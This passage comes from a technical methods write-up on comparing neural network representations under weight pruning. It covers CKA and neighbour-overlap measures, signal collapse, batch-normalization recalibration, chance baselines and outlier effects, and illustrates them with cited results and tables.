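How fine a comparison is also depends on the number of images. When Koepke and colleagues compared an image model with a language model at k = 10, the overlap was 0.135 among 1,024 images and 0.008 among 15 million. The ten nearest neighbours are much closer matches in the larger collection, and the two models had few of them in common. Two models of the same kind still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When k was always 1% of the images, the overlap between the image model and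 the language model stayed stable as the collection grew.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that comparing ten nearest neighbours among about a thousand images measures only coarse structure. Gröger and colleagues found that agreement on neighbours survives correction, and Koepke and colleagues regard this agreement as coarse too. In the pruning test, the number of neighbours, k, and the number of images must therefore stay the same along the whole curve.

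The definition in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) includes a fixed rule for breaking ties in distance, which rarely matters in an intact network. But layer collapse can give every image the same activations, so all distances tie. A rule that picks the earliest images in the file would then give two collapsed networks identical lists and a perfect score. Breaking ties at random, separately for each network, avoids this.

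### Testing the measures against known similarities

The formulas alone don't show which measure works best on real networks, so Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same design from different starting weights. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another network, which should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while no version of CCA, SVCCA or PWCCA exceeded about 15%. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

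A much broader comparison came from Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark that applies 24 measures to image, language and graph models. It has six tests:

- Two tests use models that differ only in their random seed. They check whether lower similarity goes with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions.
- Three use groups of models with different training. One varies how many labels are random, another how reliably an added shortcut, such as a coloured dot in an image, reveals the right answer, and the last how heavily the training data are altered. A good measure should find models more similar within a group than between groups.
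- The last test compares layers within a network, where similarity should fall with distance.

The measures gave uneven results for ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet categories. The neighbour measure here is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear on either list. A separation score of 1, the maximum, means that the measure separated the groups perfectly.

| Test on ResNet-18 | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | SVCCA | PWCCA |
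|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference (correlation) | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Prediction difference (correlation) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Random labels (separation) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Coloured dots (separation) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Added noise (separation) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Layer distance (correlation) | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

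No similarity measure performed best for every type of model. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph models. Jaccard similarity was the best overall choice for vision, although CKA equalled or beat it on five of the six tests in the table. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half.

The result for Jaccard similarity probably also holds for the overlap measure. If m of an image's k neighbours are shared, overlap is m/k and Jaccard similarity is m/(2k − m), so both increase with m for each image.

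The benchmark supports CKA and a neighbour measure as reasonable choices for vision models, and gives little reason to prefer SVCCA. But it does not include pruned networks, and five of its six tests use only the last hidden layer. The weak correlations in the table's first two rows are another reason to record accuracy separately.

### Which images, and how many

Sirikova and Chan mapped the similarities between unpruned models on 5,000 enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs, then ran the pruning experiments on 2,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers. They justified using CIFAR-10 partly by saying that CKA is "relatively invariant to input distribution", citing Kornblith and colleagues. But the invariances that Kornblith and colleagues establish concern transformations of the activations. Their closest evidence for the claim is that networks trained on CIFAR-10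 and on the related CIFAR-100 have similar early layers, whichever of the two test sets is used to compare them.

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested whether pairs of vision models that are relatively similar on one image collection are also relatively similar on another. They calculated CKA for every pair among 64 models on each of 23 collections. The average correlation between collections was 0.756, so the ordering of pairs was fairly consistent. The scores themselves did not transfer reliably, and pairs with moderate similarity varied most. Consistency was highest among self-supervised models, which learn without labels, and lowest when the comparison involved models trained to classify labelled images.

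Medical images produced different patterns from most other datasets. ImageNet also differed from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but less so. A pruning curve measured on ImageNetV2 should therefore not start from a score measured on CIFAR-10.

The main image set should come from the same distribution as the images used to test accuracy, and neither network should have seen any of it in training. The images should stay the same at every sparsity level, with no random cropping. Repeating the measurements on a different kind of image can show whether the shape of the curve depends on the main set.

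Sirikova and Chan's pruning images come from roughly the first 200 ImageNet classes, all of them animals, so their curves may not hold for photographs of vehicles or buildings. Using all of ImageNetV2 would give 10,000 images across 1,000 classes. Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images are enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a collection the size of ImageNet. The variety of the images also matters, because a few sharply distinct categories can produce a high score on their own.

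The survey by Klabunde and colleagues suggests a debiased version of CKA for layers with more units than images. A larger image set also allows a finer neighbour comparison. With 10,000 images, k = 10 covers 0.1% of the set and k = 100 covers 1%, so reporting both would separate fine from coarse agreement.

### Turning a layer into a matrix

A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each channel, so its output for one image might be 7 × 7 × 512 numbers. There are three common ways to turn this into the matrix that the formulas require.

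Averaging each channel over the grid gives 512 columns. Morcos and colleagues did this throughout. Averaging keeps the matrix small and makes grids of different sizes comparable, but it discards information about where in the image a feature appeared. It may also make a pruned network look less damaged than it is, because errors that vary from place to place partly cancel.

Flattening the grid keeps the positions and gives 25,088 columns. Two networks then score as similar only if they respond similarly at corresponding positions. Treating each position as a separate input gives 49 rows per image and 512 columns, which helps measures that need more rows than columns. However, both grids must line up, and neighbouring positions in one photograph are far from independent. Klabunde and colleagues used both arrangements in the benchmark's layer-distance test and described this kind of resampling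 as suboptimal.

Channel averages are a sensible default for the pruning test. If similarity stays high after pruning when measured on channel averages but falls when measured on flattened grids, the networks still represent the contents of an image similarly but no longer represent their locations similarly.

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and keep a vector, called a token, for each one. Many also have a class token, which collects information for the final classification. The benchmark uses the class token, which suits the last layer because the classifier takes that token as input. It is a poor choice for early layers, and before the first attention layer it is identical for every image, so CKA is undefined. Averaging the patch tokens works at every depth and is the closest counterpart to averaging a convolutional grid. Researchers should use the same method for both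 transformers and at every sparsity level.

In a network with skip connections, a researcher can record activations inside a block or after the skip connection has rejoined it. Kornblith and colleagues found that activations recorded after the connection resembled one another across a ResNet, while those inside the blocks did not. The benchmark uses activations recorded after the connection, which contain everything that passes to the next block. They also include what earlier blocks produced, so damage to a single block may barely show. Recording inside the blocks as well would reveal it.

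### Which layers to compare

For two networks of the same design, the natural choice is to compare layers in the same position, and the 99.3% result supports this for ordinary convolutional networks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have different numbers of layers, but both have four stages, and the grid shrinks at the same points. Kornblith and colleagues found that layers in the same stage of a ResNet resemble one another more than layers in different stages, so it is reasonable to compare the two networks at the end of each stage.

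The layers of a ResNet and a transformer do not correspond one to one. One solution is to compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and display the scores as a grid. For two networks of 12 blocks each, that means 144 scores at every sparsity level. The grid can show shifts, such as a pruned network's later layers coming to resemble another network's middle layers, but reducing it to one curve requires a further choice.

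Many researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did. This inflates the score. Under pruning, the best pair can also change from one sparsity level to the next, so the curve may stay high even while every individual pair declines from its own peak. A researcher who needs a best pair should choose it on the unpruned networks, using a separate set of images, and keep it for the whole experiment.

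Averaging over layers can hide a local failure. If three stages stay at 0.9 while the fourth falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the average drops only to 0.7, which looks like a mild decline across the network. One curve per stage avoids this and still fits on a single plot.

### Fixing the choices before pruning

For vision models, linear CKA is a good global measure of similarity and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a good local one. Procrustes is a reasonable alternative global measure because a single dominant direction affects it less. CKA has the practical advantage that its results can be compared with most published pruning comparisons, and Procrustes takes little enough compute to add as a check on the CKA result.

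Pruning can lower either CKA or neighbour overlap without lowering the other, and a combined score would hide the difference. If CKA stays high while neighbour overlap falls, the networks probably still share their dominant directions but no longer place the same images closest together. If overlap holds while CKA falls, close neighbours have stayed together but the larger arrangement has changed.

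A researcher should settle all these choices before pruning starts. Three ways of handling convolutional grids, four stages, two image sets and five measures already allow 120 versions of the experiment, and a few may show a rise at moderate sparsity by chance. The written plan should name the images, the recording points, the pooling method, the pairs of layers and both measures, including the value of k and the rule for ties. Anything tried afterwards can still be informative if the researcher labels it exploratory.

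## Telling lost weights from shrunken activations

Pruning can ruin a network's accuracy by deleting weights it needs. It can also make activations too small for later layers to use, even when the surviving weights still respond to the right features. The pruning test has to separate these two cases, because only lost weights are evidence of where the shared structure is. A few thousand unlabelled images are enough to undo much of the shrinkage without retraining.

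### How the activations shrink

Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, first examined why WoodFisher and similar methods outperform magnitude pruning. These methods estimate the effect of each deletion and adjust the surviving weights to compensate. When Saikumar and Varghese used the estimates to choose which weights to delete from MobileNet but left the surviving weights unadjusted, accuracy was at most about two percentage points better than with magnitude pruning, so nearly all of the advantage came from the adjustments. Magnitude pruning was apparently choosing reasonable weights to delete, and something else was causing most of the damage.

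They call it signal collapse: the variance of the activations shrinks from layer to layer until different images produce nearly the same activations. Consider one unit before normalization, which computes a weighted sum X = Σ wᵢhᵢ of the activations hᵢ from the previous layer. Saikumar and Varghese assume that these activations are independent of one another and have mean zero. Then

Var(X) = Σ wᵢ² Var(hᵢ)

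No term is negative, so deleting weights can only lower the variance.

Batch normalization might seem to correct this. During training, it normalizes each channel by the mean and variance of the current batch of images. It also keeps running averages of both, and it uses those once training is over:

Z = γ(X − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. After one-shot pruning, μ and σ still describe the unpruned network. If pruning cuts the variance of X by 10%, dividing by the old σ leaves the variance of Z 10% lower too.

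The next layer then receives weaker inputs and loses more of the variance through its own deleted weights. If each of 25 layers passes on 90% of the variance, the last layer's activations have 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, of their original variance and about 27% of their original standard deviation.

The 90% figure is only an illustration. For weights that follow a bell curve and inputs of equal variance, the same formula gives 96% per layer after the smallest 40% of weights are deleted, and 65% after the smallest 80% are deleted. Over ten layers, 70% of the variance remains at the lower pruning level and about 1% at the higher one, which helps explain why accuracy can hold through much of the pruning and then collapse. Saikumar and Varghese found the same pattern in MobileNet, where variance stayed close to its original level throughout the network at 40% sparsity but fell below a tenth of it after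 layer 22 at 90% sparsity.

The independence assumption is doing a lot of work here. Real activations are correlated, and activations that come out of a ReLU cannot have mean zero unless they are all zero. Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, give a formula that does without the assumption. If E is what the deleted weights used to contribute to X, the variance after pruning is

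Var(X) + Var(E) − 2 Cov(X, E)

This can be larger than Var(X). Suppose two inputs are always equal, with variance 1, and their weights are 1 and −0.5. The weighted sum has variance 0.25. Deleting the smaller weight raises it to 1, because that weight was cancelling half of the other input. We therefore need to measure whether pruning shrinks a particular network's activations.

Pruning usually leaves biases and normalization parameters intact, so their constant contributions survive while the part of the activations that depends on the image shrinks. This matters more than if everything shrank together. In *Vanishing Feature*, Qu and Horvath (2024) separated the two parts by subtracting a network's activations for an all-zero input from its activations for each image. In a VGG-16 at 80% sparsity and a ResNet-20 at 85%, the image-dependent part shrank from layer to layer until the output was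 almost independent of the image. Saikumar and Varghese saw the effect in a ResNet-20 at 90% sparsity, which assigned over 99.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images to a single class.

### Accuracy can fall while similarity stays at 1

A very small classifier shows why this is a problem for the pruning test. Its last hidden layer has one unit, with activation z. Class A scores 4z, class B always scores 0.5, and the higher score wins. There are two inputs, one from class A with z = 1 and one from class B with z = −1. Class A scores 4 on the first and −4 on the second, so the classifier gets both right.

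Now suppose pruning shrinks z tenfold. Class A's scores for the two inputs become 0.4 and −0.4, both below 0.5, so the network assigns both inputs to class B and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. CKA with the original is still exactly 1, because CKA ignores overall scale. Two different networks whose activations shrank in this way would also keep their cross-model similarity, even if one network's activations shrank far more than the other's.

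Multiplying z by 10, or lowering the constant to 0.05, restores every prediction, so nothing specific to the deleted weights has been lost. In the terms of *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, this is "preserved structure" without "preserved capability", although here a single multiplication restores the capability. When accuracy falls faster than CKA, as Sirikova and Chan report, shrinkage is one explanation to rule out before concluding that the network has lost what it needs for the task.

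### Recomputing the normalization statistics

For networks with batch normalization, Saikumar and Varghese propose a repair called REFLOW. They pass training images through the pruned network, measure the mean and variance of each channel before normalization, and replace the stored values with these. The weights, γ and β don't change. They used 50 batches of 128 images. The last column of the table shows the share of the accuracy lost to pruning that the repair recovered.

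| Network and data | Sparsity | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (unpruned: 91.6%) | 40% | 90.0% | 91.3% | 80% |
| | 80% | 54.0% | 78.5% | 65% |
| | 90% | 11.8% | 49.2% | 47% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet (unpruned: 72.0%) | 40% | 69.2% | 71.6% | 87% |
| | 70% | 6.8% | 61.5% | 84% |
| | 80% | 0.11% | 43.4% | 60% |

Some larger networks recovered even more. At 80% sparsity on ImageNet, repair raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy from under 4.1% to 78.9%, and ResNet-152's from 0.9% to 68.2%. The largest fifth of ResNeXt-101's weights still supported a good classifier, although the network's accuracy before repair made it seem to have lost nearly everything it had learned.

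These results are strong evidence that stale statistics cause much of the accuracy loss, but they don't isolate the effect of shrinkage. REFLOW replaces the mean as well as the variance, and deleting weights can shift a channel's mean too. Qu and Horvath studied a VGG-16 made by averaging the weights of two others, and found that recalibration changed its stored standard deviations a great deal and its means very little. This suggests that variance is the main problem, though pruning may differ from merging.

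Researchers knew that recalibrating batch normalization after pruning helps before they had this explanation for it. *PERP* (2023) credits the finding to a 2020 paper. *CrAM* (2022) recalibrated a ResNet-50 after one-shot global magnitude pruning and found that accuracy hardly depended on which 1,000 training images it used. For ResNet-20, Qu and Horvath got nearly the full benefit from a single batch of 64, but that is too few images to rely on in general. With small batches, recalibration lowered MobileNet's accuracy at 40% and 50% sparsity, presumably because the noise in the new estimates was greater than the error in the old ones.

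Most of the benefit of recalibration comes from the later layers. When Saikumar and Varghese recalibrated MobileNet one layer at a time, accuracy rose early if they started from the output, but improved little until they reached the deeper layers if they started from the input. Activations recorded near the output are therefore the most likely to need repair.

### Repairing channel by channel

Global magnitude pruning can nearly silence one channel and leave its neighbour in the same layer almost intact. Zhan and colleagues argue that repair should take account of this. For each channel, their method compares the variance before pruning, v, with the variance after pruning, v′. A factor of √(v/v′) would restore the old variance, but in a nearly dead channel it would mostly amplify noise. They therefore pull the factor towards 1:

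factor = s√(v/v′) + (1 − s), with s = v′/(v′ + m)

where m is the median of v′ over the layer's channels. Take m = 0.1 and two channels that both had variance 1 before pruning. One still has variance 0.4, and its factor is 1.46 instead of 1.58. The other is down to 0.001, and its factor is 1.30 instead of 31.6.

Zhan and colleagues then recalibrate batch normalization. They compare the result with recalibration alone and with a version that uses one factor per layer. They attribute the layer-wise version to REFLOW, but Saikumar and Varghese describe REFLOW as recalibration alone. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 20 batches for recalibration.

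| Network | Sparsity | No repair | Recalibration alone | One factor per layer | One factor per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70% | 10.9% | 88.6% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 41.0% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 8.2% | 53.7% | 58.8% | 63.6% |
| VGG-16 | 90% | 11.9% | 38.9% | 26.5% | 29.6% |

The choice of repair hardly matters for ResNet-50 at 70% sparsity, but it matters a great deal at 90%, where the best choice depends on the network. In VGG-16, which has no skip connections to carry a signal past a damaged layer, rescaling the channels hurt more than it helped.

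The gains at 90% are odd because multiplying a channel by a constant just before batch normalization also multiplies its mean and standard deviation by that constant. A fully recalibrated layer would subtract the new mean and divide by the new standard deviation, which would cancel the factor almost exactly. The factors probably still help because recalibration was incomplete. Software usually updates the stored statistics as a moving average, and a common default gives each new batch a weight of 10%. The starting values would then still have a weight of 12% after 20 batches, but only 0.5% after 50. Consistent with this, Zhan and colleagues find that the gap between the methods narrows with more batches. The pruning test can avoid this problem by taking a plain average over all the calibration batches, which leaves out the starting values.

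The rule that distributes sparsity across layers also affects how much accuracy a repair can recover. Zhan, Hu and He (2026), in *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability*, compared LAMP with ERK, which sets each layer's share of surviving weights from the layer's dimensions. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 had chance accuracy (10%) under either rule. After channel-wise repair, it reached 79.9% with LAMP and 70.2% with ERK. On the harder CIFAR-100, ERK was better for ResNet-34, with 41.2% against 38.1% at 95% sparsity. They did not test plain global magnitude pruning, so it is unclear how it would compare with these rules.

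Their results also include a comparison much like the one in the pruning test. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, both pruned with LAMP to 95% sparsity, had 10.3% and 10.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is about chance. Repair raised these to 85.8% and 40.6%. Two networks at chance may differ greatly in how much accuracy repair can restore, so a researcher who matches networks by accuracy loss should match them on repaired accuracy.

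Even a good repair leaves some of the damage unexplained. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 at 92.5% sparsity recovered to 4.7% accuracy with recalibration and to 26.0% with the best channel-wise repair. One epoch of fine-tuning with labels brought it to 71.5%. As with any retraining, some of that gain may be relearning, and we can't tell how much from accuracy alone.

### How repair can change CKA

Recalibration multiplies each channel by its own factor, which changes how much each channel counts in CKA. In the earlier example with four photographs, suppose the shared cat-or-dog unit was originally three times as strong as the private unit in each network, and pruning made them equal. Cross-model CKA then falls from 0.988 to 0.5. A repair that triples the shared unit's activations restores it to 0.988, although no unit distinguishes anything new. Neighbour overlap with k = 2 stays at 0.5 throughout.

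Shrinkage can also change which inputs a ReLU sets to zero. If a ReLU receives its input plus a shift of 0.5, inputs of 1 and −1 give activations of 1.5 and 0. When the inputs shrink to 0.1 and −0.1, the activations become 0.6 and 0.4, so neither input is set to zero. With a shift of −0.5, the original activations are 0.5 and 0, but both become 0 after shrinkage. Repair before the nonlinearity reverses both changes, which rescaling the shrunken activations afterward could not do.

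Recalibration can raise self-similarity partly because it returns each channel, before the nonlinearity, to the mean and spread that β and γ set in the original network. Cross-model similarity may rise for the same reason if the same features had the largest variances in both original networks. But cross-model similarity can also fall, because recalibration amplifies whatever remains in a nearly dead channel, including noise. A recovery in CKA is therefore weaker evidence that the surviving weights still hold something useful than a recovery in accuracy is.

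One partial check is to scale every channel to variance 1 before calculating CKA, both with and without repair. This removes the effect of unequal scaling in the layer being compared, but not the effects of earlier nonlinearities.

### What carries over to transformers

Transformers generally use layer normalization, which calculates the mean and variance across a layer's units separately for each input, so it has no stored statistics that pruning could make outdated. If pruning shrinks all of these activations by the same factor, the next normalization layer undoes the shrinkage.

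In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) matched up the units of two separately trained ResNet-20s and averaged their weights, which shrinks the variance of activations. With batch normalization, the averaged network had 32.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and restoring the means and spreads of its activations raised this to 94.4%. With layer normalization, the averaged network already had 90.3% accuracy, and the same repair added only about three points. Jordan and colleagues suggest that layer normalization stops the losses of variance from compounding.

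Layer normalization does not fully correct shrunken activations. Qu and Horvath applied a similar repair to pruned versions of ResNet-20 and the larger ConvNeXt-T, both with layer normalization, and accuracy improved, especially at high sparsity. Layer normalization probably falls short partly because it rescales the constant and image-dependent parts of an activation together. If the image-dependent part has shrunk to a tenth of the constant part, it is still a tenth after normalization.

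Shrinkage can also do damage between two normalization layers. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so halving both cuts the scores to a quarter. If one image patch scored 2 points higher than another before the shrinkage, it got 7.4 times as much attention. Afterward its lead is 0.5 points and it gets 1.6 times as much, so attention spreads out more evenly.

Attempts to repair transformers have had mixed results. In *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rescaled the surviving weights to roughly restore the original spread of each row and column of a weight matrix. After 50% magnitude pruning, the repair lowered perplexity (lower means better text prediction) from 14.9 to 11.6 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 395 to 174 for Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it from 311 to 735 for LLaMA-3-8B. It helped five of the nine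 models and hurt the other four. These were language models, and the correction used only the weights, so the results are a loose guide to vision transformers.

For a vision transformer, the closest equivalent of REFLOW is the repair that Qu and Horvath used. They recorded the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the unpruned network, then rescaled and shifted the pruned network's channels to match. Neither of their networks with layer normalization was a transformer, so trying the repair on a vision transformer would itself be an experiment. Sirikova and Chan found the widest gap between accuracy and CKA in vision transformers, where stale batch statistics cannot be the cause.

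### Two versions of every curve

A researcher should plot accuracy, self-similarity and cross-model similarity at every sparsity level, before and after repair. For convolutional networks with batch normalization, recalibration alone is a good standard repair. It changes no weights, needs no labels and does nearly as well as more elaborate methods at moderate sparsity. At high sparsity, channel-wise repair is worth adding to check whether an apparent collapse can be reversed.

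Both networks should use the same calibration images, about 6,400 taken from the training data and not used to measure accuracy or similarity. The repaired curves should start from unpruned networks recalibrated in the same way. Otherwise, a small change caused by recalibration alone, for example because the images were cropped differently in training, could be mistaken for an effect of pruning.

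Two more measurements take almost no extra work. The ratio of each layer's activation variance to its original value shows where the signal fades, which CKA cannot show. The share of images assigned to the most common predicted class shows whether the network makes varied mistakes or predicts the same class for every image.

If repair restores accuracy and cross-model similarity was already high before repair, the drop in accuracy was mostly a matter of scale and offset, and the surviving weights still support both the task and the similarity. If accuracy stays near chance after repair while similarity remains high, what the networks still share is not enough for the task, at least in a form that rescaling can recover. A rise in cross-model similarity that appears only after repair should be interpreted more cautiously, because the repair itself may have changed the weighting of the channels.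 Sirikova and Chan describe no repair step, so their curves are best read as measurements of unrepaired networks.

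## How pruning can change a similarity score without changing shared structure

Besides the structure two networks share, a similarity score depends on how many directions their activations vary in, on a few images with unusually strong activations, and on how each network distributes its features among its units. Pruning can change all of these, so a cross-model curve can rise or fall while the shared structure stays the same. The activations the test already records are enough to check for most of these effects.

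### A baseline that moves

Two unrelated representations usually get a CKA score above zero, and Gröger and colleagues found that this null baseline grows with the ratio of units to images. This baseline comes from the diagonals of the two similarity tables, where each image is compared with itself. Diagonal entries tend to be large, so even unrelated tables are similar there.

A layer with many units may still vary mainly in a few directions, and the baseline depends on those directions. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of network A's activations along its principal directions. The participation ratio defines the effective dimension as

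P = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

P is 50 if 50 directions share the variance equally, and close to 1 if one direction accounts for nearly all of it. Q is the same quantity for network B.

Let T_A and T_B be the networks' total variances and n the number of images. If the networks are unrelated, the squared norm of the sample covariance between them has an expected value of T_A·T_B/(n − 1), all of it from chance correlations. The squared norm of A's own sample covariance is about T_A²/P + T_A²/(n − 1), where the second term again comes from chance. The expression for B has the same form. CKA divides the first quantity by the square root of the product of the other two, so the total variances cancel:

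baseline ≈ 1 / √[(1 + (n − 1)/P)(1 + (n − 1)/Q)]

| Effective dimension of both networks | CKA baseline, 2,000 images | CKA baseline, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a nearly identical formula that uses the number of units instead of the effective dimension. The formula suits random matrices, whose columns all vary equally. For two trained layers with 2,048 units each and 2,000 images, it gives a baseline of 0.51, which is far too high if most of the variance lies in a few dozen directions.

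The baseline also affects scores for networks that really are similar. Suppose both networks vary equally in 500 directions and would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited images. With 2,000 images, the measured CKA is about 0.40. If pruning reduces the effective dimension to 20 but leaves the true similarity at 0.25, the measured score falls to 0.26, which looks like a large loss of similarity. Signal collapse could cause such a fall by concentrating the remaining variance in a few directions. Pruning could also weaken a dominant direction, which would raise the effective dimension and therefore the score.

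Neighbour overlap has a baseline of k/(n − 1), or 0.005 for ten neighbours among 2,000 images. This baseline doesn't depend on the number of units or directions, so pruning doesn't change it unless activations become tied.

### Calibrating the score

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline by shuffling. They keep A's rows in order, shuffle B's so that each image is paired with a random other one, and recalculate the score. After 200 shuffles they sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one. At the 5% level, the 191st smallest of these 201 scores is the threshold c, and the calibrated score is

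max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c))

where s is the real score. In the example above, using the baseline itself as c gives back 0.25 both before and after pruning. The actual threshold is slightly higher than the average shuffled score, so calibration is a little stricter than this.

Shuffling takes little computation because the similarity tables only need to be reordered, not recalculated. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took Gröger and colleagues 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. The average over all possible shuffles has an exact formula, √(P̂Q̂)/(n − 1), where P̂ and Q̂ are the participation ratios of the recorded activations. A researcher can plot this baseline beside the similarity curve. If the two move together, the baseline is a likely cause of the change in similarity.

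Choosing the best-matching pair of layers inflates the similarity score, so this step needs its own correction. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of B, find the highest score among all the pairs, and repeat. They then test whether the real maximum is high relative to the distribution of shuffled maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum would still inflate the result. Pruning doesn't change the number of pairs, but it can change the spread of chance scores, and therefore how much choosing the maximum inflates the score.

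Gröger and colleagues applied these corrections to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more similar than would be expected by chance.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that reasoning about independent random matrices explains why wider models score higher, because real representations are highly structured. They argue that extra dimensions let a model store features with less interference, which would mean that wider models really are more alike. Shuffling can be used without settling this question, because it uses the actual activations at each sparsity level, but it assumes that the images are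 interchangeable, which is false when they come in groups.

### Debiased CKA

Debiased CKA removes most of the baseline with a formula. Let K and L be the two similarity tables with their diagonals set to zero, and let rᵢ be the sum of row i. The debiased version of CKA's numerator is

H(K, L) = [ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (ΣKᵢⱼ)(ΣLᵢⱼ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) Σrᵢ(K)rᵢ(L)] / (n(n − 3))

and the score is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K)·H(L, L)). Unlike ordinary CKA, it can be slightly negative.

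Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose as they added columns, while debiased CKA correctly stayed near zero. They then compared image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity for the same photographs. With magnetic recordings (MEG), ordinary CKA was the same whether or not they had shuffled the recordings, so the apparent agreement did not depend on which photograph a person was seeing. Debiased CKA showed no agreement in either case.

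The debiased score still has some bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They also identify a second source of bias when the recorded units are only a sample of those in the system. The second bias matters greatly for brain recordings but less for the pruning test, where a researcher can record every unit in a layer.

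Debiasing also doesn't correct the inflation that comes from choosing the best pair of layers. In the comparison of vision and language models, debiased CKA still correlated with capability at 0.65, and only calibrating the maximum brought the correlation to −0.01. Debiased CKA is therefore enough when the pair of layers is fixed, but a curve that follows the best pair needs to be calibrated against the maximum scores from shuffled data.

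### A few directions or a few images

A single image can dominate a CKA score computed from thousands. Suppose two unrelated networks process 2,000 images, each with an effective dimension of 100 and activation vectors of length about 1. Their CKA is about 0.05. Now suppose one image produces a vector 20 times as long in both networks. Its similarity to itself is 400 in each network's table of pairwise similarities, which adds 160,000 to the numerator of CKA, while all the other entries together add about 2,000. CKA rises to about 0.74. If pruning then halves the length of that vector in both networks, CKA drops to about 0.21, although the activations for the other 1,999 images are unchanged.

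Shuffling does not detect this, because a shuffle almost never pairs the outlying image with itself, so the threshold stays low. Debiased CKA ignores the diagonal, so it detects the problem, but only if there is a single such image, and real networks can have several. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces the blocks of near-identical layers in large networks to a few dominant inputs, such as images of a single solid colour. The activation vectors for these inputs are much longer than usual and point in similar directions, so they also produce large entries off the diagonal. Removing these inputs consistently made the blocks disappear.

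A simple check is to list the 1% of images with the longest centered activation vectors in either network at any sparsity level, remove them from the whole experiment and redraw the curve. Another is to use a different similarity function. The blocks were strongest with linear CKA and weaker with cosine similarity or a Gaussian function that emphasises nearby images. The Gaussian version needs more data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, scores from a narrow Gaussian still varied slightly more with 30,000 images than linear CKA scores did with 10,000.

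A single direction can dominate in the same way even without outlying images. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing the first principal component from each layer nearly eliminated the block structure. The layers in a block still transformed their inputs nonlinearly, despite their high CKA. In the pruning test, a researcher can remove the first principal component from both networks and recalculate CKA. A large drop shows that much of the score depended on the dominant direction, but it doesn't show that the score was false, because both networks may have learned that direction.

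Transformers are especially prone to this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of about 8,000 in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such large activations, one or two directions held 50% to 90% of the variance, while in models without them it took hundreds of directions to account for that much. In an extreme case reported in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging over all the tokens in a text gave a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 for any two words, because one early token dominated the average. Excluding the first token position fixed this.

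CKA subtracts each unit's mean, so an activation that is equally large for every image doesn't affect the score. But if an activation of 8,000 varies by 1% between images, that variation of 80 may outweigh the variation in all the other units. Vision transformers process images differently from how language models process text, so it is worth plotting the variance of each unit and token position before averaging the tokens.

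### Changing CKA while the network works as before

The next layer of a network may ignore a direction that has a large effect on CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning*, showed that they could change CKA greatly with little effect on what a network does. One way, as Murphy and colleagues explain, is to shift the activations for a subset of the inputs. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers set the CKA scores between several layers to values chosen in advance while leaving the network's function almost unchanged.

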